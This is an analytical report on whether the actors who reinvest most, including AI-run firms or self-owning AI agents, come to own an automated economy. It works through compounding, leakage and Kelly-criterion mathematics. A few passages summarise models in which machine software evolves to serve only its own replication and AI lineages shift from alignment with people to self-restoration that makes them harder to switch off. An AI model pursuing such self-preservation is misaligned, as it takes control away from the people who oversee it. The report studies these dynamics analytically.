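# Do the Actors Who Reinvest Most End Up Owning an Automated Economy?

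## The claim and the conditions it needs

An owner of productive assets, such as machines, software or shares in companies, can spend the income from them or reinvest it in more assets. The wealth of owners who reinvest more of their income tends to grow faster, and if the difference lasts long enough, they end up with most of the total. Writers have made this claim about family fortunes, firms and states. It now also appears in forecasts about artificial intelligence, where the owners whose wealth grows fastest could be companies run by AI systems, software copies of human brains, or AI agents that own property themselves. These forecasts imply that people, who consume much of what they earn, will own a shrinking share of the wealth.

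In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel make a strong version of the claim. They argue that once machines can replace workers, almost everything will eventually belong to whoever is richest at the transition, or more precisely to those among the rich who save most and invest for the long run.

### Two owners

Suppose Ada and Ben each have $100 million, earn 10% a year on it and have no other income. Each year Ada spends 2% of her fortune and Ben spends 8% of his, so hers grows by 8% a year and his by 2%. Both get richer, but after fifty years Ada has about $4.7 billion and Ben about $270 million, so Ada holds roughly 95% of their combined wealth. After about 25 years Ada also spends more than Ben, because 2% of her fortune is by then more than 8% of his.

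A few terms make this general. Wealth is the value of an actor's assets minus debts, and the rate of return, r, is the yearly income from each dollar of wealth after wear and tear. The reinvestment rate, s, is the fraction of income that goes back into productive assets (80% for Ada, 20% for Ben). The consumption-to-wealth ratio, c, is yearly consumption divided by wealth (2% and 8%). For an actor who lives on capital income alone, wealth grows at the rate

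g = r − c = s × r.

The growth gap, Δ, is the difference between two actors' growth rates, here six percentage points. An actor can grow faster by spending less or by earning a higher return, so the one who reinvests the largest fraction won't necessarily win. Someone who earns 12% and reinvests half of it outgrows someone who earns 5% and reinvests all of it.

The forecast also depends on whether it is about shares of wealth, income or consumption. In the first year, Ada and Ben have equal wealth and income, but Ben accounts for 80% of consumption.

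### What has to hold

For Ada's lead to turn into ownership of nearly everything, four conditions have to hold:

1. The actors' wealth grows at different rates.
2. The difference persists.
3. The fast growers' returns do not fall relative to other people's as they get bigger.
4. Nothing moves the wealth back.

Trammell and Patel show how much depends on the first of these. If everyone in an automated economy faced the same taxes, suffered no shocks, saved at the same rate and earned the same return, inequality would level off at a very high level, with a Gini coefficient for income of perhaps 0.95, where 0 means equality and 1 means that one person gets everything. (The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.) They expect inequality to keep rising, because the rich have tended to save more and because large investors can reach opportunities, such as private companies,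 that small ones can't. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), lasting differences in return like those economists observe in real data produce the extreme top of the wealth distribution. It is less clear whether those differences would survive automation, since AI might give small savers better access to investments, and Trammell and Patel themselves call the outcome a race.

Persistence depends on whether owners keep wanting to accumulate. In a June 2026 interview, Patel argued that selection will favour firms or agents that want to grow, much as evolution favoured creatures with certain drives. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, objected that people usually tire of accumulation. They have enough pleasures, they want admiration, and the great industrialists ended up building libraries. Trammell answered that exceptions already exist and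 have failed to take over only because heirs squandered the money or foundations spent it. Imas had no reply to the point that a handful of exceptions might be enough. That point seems logically right, since the argument needs a few owners who never stop rather than a change in typical tastes. But it relies heavily on fortunes not being dissipated, as they normally have been so far.

Whether a fall in everyone's returns narrows the gap between Ada's and Ben's growth rates depends on how they set their spending. If they go on spending 2% and 8% of their wealth, the gap stays at six points whatever the return is. If they go on reinvesting 80% and 20% of their income, the gap is 0.6 × r, where r is the return, so it halves when the return halves. A fall that hits only the fast grower narrows the gap in both cases. For states, Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* raises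 a further objection to its own scenario. Countries trade, so growth may belong more to a trading bloc than to the country that saves, and a country with 25% of world output could face a bloc with the other 75%.

Wealth can flow back to others through heirs, gifts, theft, bad management or the state. As a remedy, Trammell and Patel propose a progressive tax on capital, which would ensure that wealth flows back through the state.

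### Who is being selected

"AI will own the economy" can describe three quite different arrangements.

In the first, people own AI-run firms and decide how much of the profit to take out, so selection acts on the owners. The AI may raise the return on everyone's shares, but the owners who consume least still grow richer relative to the others. Patel's example is Mark Zuckerberg, who could have Meta pay out its earnings and spend them but prefers to have it build data centres. A firm's reinvestment rate doesn't reliably show how much its owners reinvest, because a shareholder in a company that retains all its profit can still sell shares and spend the proceeds.

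In the second arrangement, people keep the shares but AI managers decide what to do with the earnings. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models something close to this. Each firm is a single machine, and its software divides the output between new machines and goods for people. A new machine inherits the software of the machine that built it, occasionally with a small error. People own the firms, which maximise profit.

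If buyers can read the software perfectly, machines biased towards building more machines die out, because they sell at a low price and firms give them less of the work. If buyers see only a noisy signal of performance, however precise, small biases always spread. A slightly biased machine looks almost exactly like an efficient one, and as the bias gets smaller, the price penalty shrinks much faster than the advantage in copying. In the only stable equilibrium, machines make nothing but machines, and human consumption falls to zero. The model fixes the supply of electricity, which limits the size of the economy, so this happens without runaway growth.

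Selection here acts on the software, regardless of how thrifty the shareholders are. The theorem depends heavily on new machines inheriting their software from existing ones. Owners could break this chain of copying if they were able to install freshly checked software in every new machine. The theorem also describes where the process ends without indicating how long it would take.

In the third arrangement, the AI agents own themselves, and selection acts on them directly. What counts as consumption for such an agent is unclear. For the arithmetic above, the term is better limited to spending on ends that earn nothing. Electricity that keeps a working agent running looks more like a business cost, since the agent's income stops without it. The economist Anton Korinek, in Darden Ideas to Action's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, instead compares the electricity that machines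 absorb to the food that humans eat.

Reinvestment can also serve purposes other than growth. In the model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a lineage of AI systems can get people to restore it by being aligned with them, or it can invest part of its yield in restoring itself. Once that investment becomes productive enough, selection abruptly switches to favoring self-restoration, and the aligned share drops to zero. So an agent that reinvests its income may be getting bigger, or it may be getting harder to do without or switch off, and either can happen without the other.

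### Why scarce labour has protected low savers

The strong form of the claim requires capital to keep earning a good return as it accumulates, whoever owns it. Historically, the need for workers has prevented this, since someone with two hands gets little use from a third hammer. As capital per worker grows, each further unit earns less and each hour of work becomes more valuable.

If Ada and Ben earn equal wages and each saves a fixed fraction of total income, Ada's accumulation lowers the return on both fortunes and raises both wages. Ben keeps adding to his wealth from his wages, so if technology doesn't improve and returns fall far enough, the ratio of Ada's wealth to Ben's levels off instead of growing without limit.

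The strength of this correction depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far firms shift from workers to equipment when wages rise relative to the cost of equipment. As capital accumulates, its share of total income falls if the elasticity is below one (capital and labour are "gross complements") and rises if it is above one (they are "gross substitutes").

Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that capital and labour have long been substitutes, and that inequality therefore tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. His best-known formula is r > g, meaning that the return on capital exceeds the economy's growth rate. The formula alone does not settle much. Mookherjee and Ray cite critics who showed that it fits standard growth models in which labour's share never declines. Also, an owner's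 wealth does not grow if the owner spends the whole return.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between about 20% and 40%, which would be a coincidence if machines could easily replace workers. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital is not highly substitutable for labour. Inventors have mostly worked on saving labour, which suggests that labour was the bottleneck. The leading economies have also grown at a roughly steady pace for centuries, whereas each technical advance could have raised the growth rate permanently if capital had been able to expand production without more workers.

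Piketty's opposing evidence comes from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when capital was scarce relative to output and its share of income fell instead of rising. Trammell and Patel respond that regulation was unusually heavy then, and that Matthew Rognlie's corrections for depreciation, prices and housing reverse the pattern. Rognlie's broader view is that concentration partly corrects itself through falling profits. Brad DeLong, writing for Project Syndicate in 2015, responded to that view with "perhaps". Trammell and Patel seem to have the stronger argument about the past, though they concede that capital's share has recently risen, to as much as 44% by one American measure.

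### What full automation would change

Full automation here means that capital can do all the work needed to make more capital, as when robots build and run other robots. Extra machines then don't require extra workers, so accumulating capital need not drive down its return. Wages may still rise in absolute terms, but they become too small a part of total income for Ben to keep up. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the growth models and find that automating production alone would robustly raise growth and lower labour's share of income, even before machines do any research.

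Technology alone won't sustain a machine economy if its owners consume too much of the proceeds. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) includes a separate test of whether the saving generated within that economy covers what it needs to keep going.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that the endpoint is likely, because capital's share of income could rise without reaching 100%. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task, a 100% share requires the return on capital to stay above depreciation plus the return savers require for waiting, forever and however much capital accumulates. Rapid progress makes that harder by making last year's equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, the return must stay above 33%. If it ever falls below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital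 taking 70% or 80% of income.

This is a good objection to the prediction that labour's share will vanish, and in Albrecht's middle scenario wages would still give low savers some protection. It is less relevant to who ends up with the capital, because the savers in Albrecht's model are all equally impatient, which leaves that question open.

There may also be things that people want only from other people. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this the "relational sector". Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) shows that even a mild taste for such things could in principle keep labour's share high, because people tire of machine-made goods as they become plentiful. Trammell doubts that it will, partly because inventors keep finding new things for machines to make, and partly because wealth will drift towards people who never tire of capital, so that their tastes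 come to dominate spending. The second reason may be true, but it assumes the claim this report examines.

Nobody knows when full substitution will arrive, or whether it will. Trammell and Patel cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues that gave a median date just after 2100 for machines able to automate all human work, and a 25% chance by 2058. The experts in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), who answered in April and May that year, gave a median 80% chance that most of their panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, their median forecast for the year was 2050. But their definition covers only non-physical work, and an economy of self-building factories needs physical work too.

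Economists expect a slower effect on work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they gave exceptionally rapid progress a 14% chance. Even in that scenario, their median forecast has 55.0% of American adults in the labour force in 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. That doesn't rule out the world Trammell and Patel describe, since people can keep working while their wages shrink to a tiny share of total income.

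## Calculating how fast the higher reinvestor gains share

Ada's share of the pair's wealth rose from half to about 95% in fifty years. A short equation gives the time for other starting shares and growth gaps.

### The share equation

Put the high reinvestors in one group, with total wealth H, and everyone else, the spenders, in another, with total wealth S. The high reinvestors' share is x = H/(H + S). If H grows at the rate g_H and S at the rate g_S, total wealth grows at the average of the two rates, weighted by share: ḡ = x·g_H + (1 − x)·g_S. A group's share grows at the group's own rate minus this average. For the high reinvestors the difference is (1 − x)Δ, so the yearly change in their share is

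x′ = x(1 − x)Δ.

With a gap of four points, a group that holds half of all wealth increases its share by one percentage point a year. A group that holds 1% gains only 0.04 points, which would be hard to notice in wealth statistics.

The ratio of the two holdings, H/S, is easier to follow than the share. Both holdings grow exponentially, so after t years the ratio has grown by a factor of e^(Δt), and its logarithm rises by Δ every year:

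ln[x/(1 − x)] = ln[x₀/(1 − x₀)] + Δt,

where x₀ is the starting share. The share itself follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve. Getting from 1% to half takes ln 99/Δ years, or about 4.6/Δ, and getting from half to 99% takes as long again. Midway through the wait for half, the group still holds only 9%.

Krug (2018), in *Population Genetics and Evolution*, derives this equation for two types of organism, with one type's reproductive advantage in place of Δ. *Evolutionary Model of a Anonymous Consumer Durable Market* (2013) derives the same curve for a product with a constant advantage over its competitors. The general form for any number of types is the replicator equation, x_i′ = x_i(g_i − ḡ), in which type i gains share while it grows faster than the average and loses share while it grows more slowly. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, shows that the replicator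 equation holds even if each type's growth rate depends on the size of all the others.

Moderately thrifty owners can therefore gain share for generations and then lose it. Suppose three groups start with 94%, 5% and 1% of wealth, and their fortunes grow by 1%, 3% and 5% a year. The middle group's share rises to about 20% over 114 years. By then the fastest-growing group has raised the average growth rate to 3%, the same as the middle group's, and the middle group's share falls after that.

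In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher stated a theorem about this rise in the average. In the two-group case, the average growth rate rises by x(1 − x)Δ² a year, which equals the variance of growth rates across all the dollars in the economy. So a shift of wealth towards high reinvestors also speeds up total growth, as long as the groups' own growth rates stay fixed. Baez points out that changes in those rates also affect the average. If returns fall as capital accumulates, total growth can slow throughout a takeover, though the high reinvestors still gain share whenever Δ is positive.

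*Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) models both effects. AI shifts income from workers to capitalists, who save more of it, so total saving rises. The extra saving lowers the return that investors require. Automation causes the shift in this model, whereas in the share equation compounding alone is enough to cause one.

### Three worked cases

Each of these cases starts with high reinvestors who own 1% of all wealth.

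Suppose the high reinvestors consume 1% of their wealth a year, the spenders consume 5%, and both earn the same return. The high reinvestors' wealth then grows four percentage points a year faster, and they own half the total wealth after 4.6/0.04, or about 115 years.

Now suppose that capital returns 30% a year, and that the high reinvestors reinvest 90% of their income and the spenders 50%. Their fortunes grow at 27% and 15% a year, a gap of twelve points, so the wait is about 38 years. Average growth rises from 15% to 21% over that time.

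If the reinvestment rates stay the same but capital doubles every month when its owners reinvest everything, the continuously compounded return is about 69% a month, since ln 2 is about 0.69. The gap in growth rates is 40% of that, or about 28 percentage points a month, so the high reinvestors reach a half share in about 17 months.

These figures assume continuous compounding, which matters more at higher rates. If the 30% return arrives once a year instead, the two fortunes grow by factors of 1.27 and 1.15, and the wait is 46 years instead of 38. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) shows that Fisher's theorem also depends on this distinction: it is exact for instantaneous growth rates, but for growth factors per period, the average rises by the variance divided by the mean.

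Some forecasters consider a 30% return and a monthly doubling possible, though both are far outside ordinary experience. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that robots able to build more robots would at first double in number in about a year. One of its two methods starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced value equal to about half the worth of its physical capital. That suggests a doubling time of two years, which AI management and round-the-clock operation might shorten. The paper also estimates, by analogy with how fast fruit flies and rats multiply, that the doubling time could fall to days or weeks at the limit of what technology allows. These are rough guesses, and the last doubling of the world's robots took six years.

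At reinvestment rates of 90% and 50%, this kind of takeover takes 16.6 times as long as fully reinvested capital takes to double, or about 17 years if the doubling time is one year. Total wealth grows about 600-fold over that period, whatever the doubling time. An economy that hits physical limits after a 50-fold expansion would therefore not grow enough for the takeover to happen.

### Whether spending keeps pace with income

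The 17-month figure depends heavily on the assumption that spenders keep consuming half of their income. In an economy that doubles monthly, they would be consuming at an annual rate of more than four times their wealth, and their consumption would have to rise about 300-fold over the 17 months. A state fighting a war might spend that much, but it is hard to imagine a household doing so.

A standard model of saving gives a different pattern. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) sets the return on capital equal to the typical discount rate plus the product of people's risk aversion, estimated at about one, and the growth rate of consumption. With risk aversion at one, an owner who lives on capital income consumes a fixed fraction of wealth each year, equal to their discount rate, whatever the return is. At a 30% return, someone with a discount rate of 3% reinvests 90%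 of income and someone with a rate of 15% reinvests 50%, as in the 38-year case. If capital then starts to double every month, they reinvest 99.6% and 98.2%, but the gap between their growth rates stays at twelve points a year, so the wait is still 38 years.

As with Ada and Ben, faster growth speeds up the takeover only if consumption keeps pace with income. If consumption keeps pace with wealth instead, the economy may reach its physical limits before the higher reinvestor has gained much share.

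The same distinction applies to charitable foundations. American law typically requires them to spend 5% of their assets each year, and Trammell and Patel expect this minimum to become nearly meaningless once returns are many times higher. They seem right about a foundation's absolute size, but the foundation would still grow five percentage points a year more slowly than an otherwise identical fund that pays out nothing. If the two started at equal size, the fund would be 99 times as large as the foundation after 92 years, at any rate of return.

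### Spending a fixed sum

Consumption may also fail to keep pace with wealth. Take a spender with starting wealth W who consumes a constant amount C each year, while capital returns r. Wealth changes by rW − C at the start, and after t years it is

W(t) = (W − C/r)e^(rt) + C/r.

The spender can in effect set aside C/r, which earns enough to cover the consumption forever, and reinvest everything the rest earns. Someone who started equally rich and consumed nothing would have We^(rt) at time t. The ratio of the spender's fortune to that person's approaches 1 − C/(rW), so the spender permanently loses only the fraction C/(rW) of the original stake.

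If Ben starts with $100 million and always spends $8 million a year, he loses 80% of his stake at a 10% return. At 30% he loses 27%, and if capital doubles monthly he loses about 1%. Faster growth protects him, because the sum he has to set aside gets smaller. (If C is larger than rW, he eats into his capital from the start and eventually has nothing.)

The share equation still holds here, but the gap is no longer constant. The gap between Ben and someone who consumes nothing is C/W(t), which shrinks as Ben's fortune grows. The gaps over all future years add up to a finite number, so the log ratio levels off. One side takes over completely only if the gaps add up without limit, so growing faster every year isn't enough.

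If consumption starts at C and grows at a rate k that is lower than r, the fraction lost is C/((r − k)W), as long as this is less than one. If Ben starts by spending $8 million a year and spends 2% more each year, he loses 29% of his stake at a 30% return. At a 10% return the formula gives 8/(10 − 2) = 1, a total loss. This is the original example, in which Ben's wealth and consumption both grew by 2% a year while Ada's wealth grew by 8%. Ben keeps a lasting share only if his consumption grows more slowly than his wealth does at the start, which is a stricter condition than growing more slowly than r.

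The table applies the three spending rules to the same two groups. The high reinvestors again start with 1% of wealth, and at a 30% return each group's starting consumption is the same under all three rules.

| How the groups set their consumption | 30% yearly return | Capital doubling monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fraction of income (10% against 50%) | Half of all wealth in 38 years | Half in 17 months |
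| Fixed fraction of wealth (3% against 15% a year) | Half in 38 years | Half in 38 years |
| Fixed sum (3% against 15% of starting wealth a year) | Share levels off at 1.8% | Share levels off at 1.01% |

Economic theory doesn't settle which rule very rich owners would follow. *A Theory of the Saving Rate of the Rich* (2020) studies people whose preferred spending plans scale with their means. As they get richer, their consumption becomes roughly a straight-line function of their wealth. But when capital can suffer losses, the slope of that line can be zero, so they save nearly all of each extra dollar and their saving rate approaches 100%. If the spenders behaved this way, their growth rate would catch up with the high reinvestors', and the high reinvestors could stop gaining share.

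The fixed-sum result may matter most for people whose needs grow slowly. They could keep nearly all their share of wealth through a period of very fast growth if they own capital when the growth begins.

A single splurge also does limited but lasting damage. An owner who spends half of a fortune at once falls behind by a factor of two, as far as a four-point gap in growth rates would put them behind in 17 years. In an economy where people earn wages, heirs can catch up by working and saving. Trammell and Patel argue that under full automation neither the splurger nor the heirs could ever recover. That holds if the other owners keep saving at least as much as the splurger and the heirs do. Heirs who saved more than everyone else would catch up at a rate equal to the difference between their growth rate and that of the other owners.

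### Leakage

High reinvestors may also lose wealth to people who spend more of it. Suppose that this dissipation moves a fraction δ of their wealth to the spenders each year, and that the spenders treat the money as they treat the rest of theirs. The transfer leaves total wealth unchanged at the moment it happens, so the share equation only needs one extra term:

x′ = x(1 − x)Δ − δx.

The share stops changing when (1 − x)Δ = δ. At that point the spenders hold

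1 − x = δ/Δ.

With a growth gap of four points and leakage of 1% a year, the spenders keep a quarter of all wealth indefinitely, although their own investments always grow more slowly. With leakage of 2%, they keep half. If leakage (δ) equals or exceeds the growth gap (Δ), the high reinvestors' share shrinks towards zero. In the 115-year case, leakage of 1% a year also delays the halfway point to about year 167.

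The same leakage matters less when the gap is wider. Leakage of 1% a year leaves the spenders with 8% of wealth when the gap is twelve points, and 0.3% in the monthly-doubling case. But these figures depend on the yearly leakage rate staying the same however fast the economy grows. Fortunes pass to heirs only about once a generation, but theft and bad management could speed up along with the economy. Real fortunes have usually leaked, and a tax has the same effect if the state gives the proceeds to people who spend them.

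The prediction that spenders end up with everything also requires wealth to leak only from high reinvestors to spenders. If some spenders' heirs turn thrifty, high reinvestors never disappear. With a gap of four points, leakage of 5% a year and a return flow of 1% of the spenders' wealth a year, the high reinvestors' share settles at 31% of total wealth.

The balance between selection and mutation in evolutionary biology is a close parallel. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) splits the change in a population's average fitness into the effect of selection, which raises it, and the effect of mutation, which usually lowers it. When mutation is strong, a moderately fit type whose offspring stay viable can beat a fitter type whose offspring mostly fail. Fortunes should behave similarly, since the growth rate that matters is net of losses, g_H − δ. A family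 that grows its wealth by 6% a year and loses 1% to spendthrift heirs will get richer faster than one that grows its wealth by 8% and loses 4%.

Harris also considers AI systems that design their own successors, with people deciding how much computing power each line receives. Average fitness may not rise, because a successor can differ completely from the system that designed it. But it does converge on the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper bound and every system has a fixed minimum chance of producing a locked copy of itself. Reliable copying could therefore help a line of AI agents in the way a low δ helps a family fortune. In the model, the systems can't communicate with each other or adapt their designs to what people or other systems do.

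Spenders can keep a share without any leakage if the gap closes as the high reinvestors gain share. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) applies the share equation to disciplined traders and traders who follow emotion or rules of thumb. Disciplined traders profit from the others' mistakes, so their advantage falls as they become more common. In one numerical example, their share settles at 37.5% of the market from any starting point.

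If the advantage instead grows with the group's share, Zhang finds a threshold above which the group takes over and below which it dies out. Something like this could happen to high reinvestors if large fortunes earn better returns than small ones. A group with 1% of wealth might then earn such low returns that its share shrinks even though it reinvests more than its richer rivals. Zhang assumes a straight-line relation between share and advantage and does not test it on market data, so the example shows that coexistence is possible but not how common it is.

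### Starting from almost nothing

The waiting time depends on the logarithm of the starting ratio, so it grows slowly as the initial share shrinks. A group that starts with one part in a million needs ln(999,999)/Δ years, or about 13.8/Δ, to reach half. That is three times the wait from 1%, although the starting share is 10,000 times smaller. From that start, the three worked cases take about 345 years, 115 years and 50 months. Each further tenfold cut in the starting share adds 2.3/Δ years, or 58 years with a gap of four percentage points and 19 years with a gap of twelve.

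But a group that starts with a tiny share needs far more total growth to catch up. If it reinvests 90% and everyone else reinvests 50%, a group that began with 1% of total wealth will own half after total wealth has grown about 600-fold. A group that began with one part in a million needs about 60-million-fold growth. Because resources are finite, growth could easily end before the smaller group owns half.

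A tiny group also has to survive its early years, which depends partly on luck, and the share equation leaves luck out. In Krug's model of a large population, the descendants of a single organism with a 4% reproductive advantage have only about a 4% chance of taking over, because the line usually dies out by accident while it is still small. A fortune spread over thousands of investments is much safer than a single organism, but a line of AI agents that begins with one firm might not be.

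## Adding risk: which bets maximise long-run growth

In the calculations so far, every owner earned a known return. Real returns vary, and an owner who reinvests carries each year's gain or loss into the next year, so the average return is a poor guide to who ends up rich.

### Why average wealth misleads

Suppose an investment multiplies a fortune by 2.2 in a good year and by 0.4 in a bad one, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.3, so expected wealth grows by 30% a year. But one good year and one bad year together multiply the fortune by 2.2 × 0.4 = 0.88, a loss of about 6% a year. After twenty years, expected wealth is 190 times the starting sum, while an owner who had ten good years and ten bad ones has 28% of it left. After a century, expected wealth is about 250 billion times the starting sum, but the median owner has lost 99.8% of what they started with.

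A few very lucky histories account for the high average, and they become rarer and more extreme as time passes. We can use logarithms to work out what happens to nearly everyone else. Wealth is the starting amount multiplied by each year's factor, so the logarithm of wealth is a sum. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent terms approaches its expected value. An owner's long-run growth rate is therefore the expected logarithm of the yearly factor, which here is (ln 2.2 + ln 0.4)/2, or about −0.064.

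### The Kelly rule

Owners can usually choose how much to put at risk. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out the best choice for a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire while bets are still open. If the wire is always right, the gambler should stake everything and double the money each time. If it is sometimes wrong, staking everything still gives the highest expected capital, but the gambler loses everything the first time a message is wrong.

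Suppose the gambler instead stakes a fraction f of current wealth at even odds, and wins with probability p. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so the long-run growth rate per bet is

G(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

The slope of this curve is p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero at

f* = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

For an even-money bet, the Kelly rule is to stake a fraction of wealth equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. In general, the rule is to choose the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth.

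Kelly used the logarithm because winnings go back into the next bet, not because of how much the gambler enjoys money. He noted that a gambler who may stake one dollar a week and can't reinvest should maximise expected winnings instead. So the penalty for taking too much risk falls on the owners who reinvest, the same ones the forecast is about.

The paper also shows that, at fair odds, the gambler's highest possible growth rate equals the rate at which the wire transmits information, as the mathematician Claude Shannon had defined it. So if two owners reinvest equally and choose their stakes equally well, the wealth of the one who predicts better will grow faster.

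### A coin that lands heads 60% of the time

For an even-money bet won 60% of the time, the Kelly stake is 20% of wealth. Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, calculated the results of this stake for a player who starts with $25 and bets 300 times. The table adds three other stakes.

| Stake on each bet | Long-run growth per bet | Expected wealth after 300 bets | Median wealth after 300 bets |
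|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.5% | $9,500 | $2,300 |
| 20% | +2.0% | $3.2 million | $10,500 |
| 40% | −0.2% | $270 billion | $12 |
| 100% | Ruin at the first loss | $14 trillion trillion | $0 |

Expected wealth rises with the stake up to 100%. The growth rate peaks at a stake of 20% and turns negative above about 39%, although the coin still favours the player. A player who stakes everything on every bet has about one chance in 27,000 of having any money left after twenty bets.

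Overconfidence can have the same effect as recklessness. A bettor who thinks this coin lands heads 70% of the time and applies the Kelly rule correctly will stake 40% and slowly go broke. If they thought the coin was fair, they would stake nothing and keep the $25.

Haghani and Dewey also gave 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young finance professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. They told the players that heads would come up 60% of the time, and capped the payout at $250. By their estimate, about 95% of players would have reached the cap by staking a constant 10% to 20%. Only 21% did, and 28% went bust. Eighteen players staked their whole balance on a single flip. This was one small game with little at stake, but it suggests that people differ greatly in how well they choose their stakes, even when they know the odds. (How AI models bet is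 a separate question, which researchers can measure directly.)

### Investments with continuous returns

Most investments produce many small gains and losses instead of one win or loss. Suppose an owner keeps a fraction f of wealth in a risky asset with average return μ and standard deviation σ, and the rest in a safe asset that returns r. When gains and losses are small, ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2, so the growth rate is approximately

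G(f) = r + f(μ − r) − f²σ²/2.

The last term is the cost of volatility. The best stake is the excess return divided by the variance:

f* = (μ − r)/σ².

The coin's average profit is 0.20 per dollar staked and its variance is 0.96, so the formula gives a stake of about 21%, nearly the same as before.

An owner who takes half the Kelly stake gets three quarters of the extra growth, and one who takes twice the Kelly stake gets none. This makes it much safer to stake too little than too much when the odds are uncertain. Haghani and Dewey put the return on American shares over the previous fifty years at a little over 5% a year after inflation, with a standard deviation of about 15%. If cash kept up with inflation, the Kelly formula gives a stake of 0.05/0.0225, or about 2.2 times the investor's wealth, which means borrowing $1.20 for each dollar owned. An investor who did that when the true excess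 return was half as large would have done no better than by holding cash.

Volatility can also cancel the growth advantage from saving more, such as Ada's six-point lead over Ben. If both earn the same average return, but Ben's is steady and Ada's has a standard deviation of 35%, volatility lowers her long-run growth by about six points a year.

### In what sense the Kelly bettor wins

Kelly compared the growth-maximising gambler only with rivals who always stake some other fixed fraction. Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, let rivals change their stakes in any way in response to past results. If a rival's shortfalls in expected log growth add up without limit, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the rival's almost surely grows without limit. If the shortfalls have a finite sum, the rival's wealth stays above some positive fraction of the Kelly bettor's.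 The spender with a fixed yearly budget kept a lasting share for the same reason. Breiman also showed that no strategy has a shorter expected time to reach a very large wealth target than Kelly betting.

The Kelly bettor therefore "dominates" only in the sense that their probability of being ahead approaches one. Other strategies can have higher expected wealth. On the 60% coin, staking everything raises expected wealth by 20% a bet, compared with 4% for the Kelly bettor.

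The ratio of the two fortunes explains how both facts can be true. After twenty bets on the same flips, the reckless player has one chance in 27,000 of holding 27,000 times as much as the Kelly bettor, and otherwise has nothing. The expected ratio is exactly one, although the ratio itself almost certainly falls to zero. *Optimal strategies for repeated games* extends Breiman's results to a much wider class of bets and shows that no rival strategy can raise this expected ratio above one.

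In an economy with many reckless actors, though, a few will probably be extraordinarily lucky. The richest actor at any given time could be one of them, so a list of the richest can make bold betting look wiser than it is.

The economist Paul Samuelson objected for decades to treating the Kelly rule as advice. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted 2011), he argued that maximising growth doesn't maximise expected utility, even approximately, for people whose utility isn't logarithmic. Logarithmic utility means that each doubling of wealth brings the same gain in satisfaction. Someone with more fear of losses, whose utility is −1/wealth, would stake only about 10% of their wealth on the 60% coin, however many bets remained. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011), Samuelson accepted in the opening sentence that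 the Kelly bettor would almost certainly end up richer, but he said that he acted to suit his own taste for risk.

This is a sound objection to the Kelly rule as advice, but it does little to weaken a prediction about who will own the economy. Selection depends on who holds the wealth, even though a cautious investor may be content with a shrinking share. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, quotes the economist Harry Markowitz, who similarly argues that one portfolio can do better than another in the long run without being the right choice for an investor with a finite life.

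Samuelson's other warning, that no finite number of bets guarantees success, bears more directly on the forecast. Ziemba reports 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each bet with an expected profit of 14% on the amount staked. Starting from $1,000, the median Kelly bettor finished with about $17,000, and one in six finished with more than $100,000. But 13% finished with no more than they started with, and the unluckiest had $18.

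Long-run results can also take a very long time to appear. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, calculates that a Kelly bettor with a 53% chance of winning needs about 385 bets to double the bankroll. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the wait for superior performance is moderate when risk is low but can be quite long for risky business ventures and undiversified speculation.

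The wait is long for shares too. If their annual excess return is one third of its standard deviation, roughly the historical figure for American shares, an investor who stakes the full Kelly amount needs about 390 years to have a 95% chance of being ahead of one who stakes half as much. Selection between two sensible attitudes to risk could therefore be much slower than selection between high and low savers, though it works much faster against actors who stake far too much. The wait could also be shorter for an AI system that made thousands of small, independent bets a day.

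All of this takes the odds as given. In a market, the traders' own demand moves prices, which can change who survives.

### Shared and independent risk

Biologists and economists have studied a similar problem for lineages, groups of individuals with a common ancestor. Independent risk affects each member separately and averages out across the lineage, whereas shared risk hits all members at once.

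If each member of a large lineage separately takes the gamble that multiplies wealth by 2.2 or 0.4, about half succeed in every round, and the lineage grows by 30% a round. If one coin flip decides the outcome for everyone, the lineage shrinks by about 6% a round, even though each member faces the same odds.

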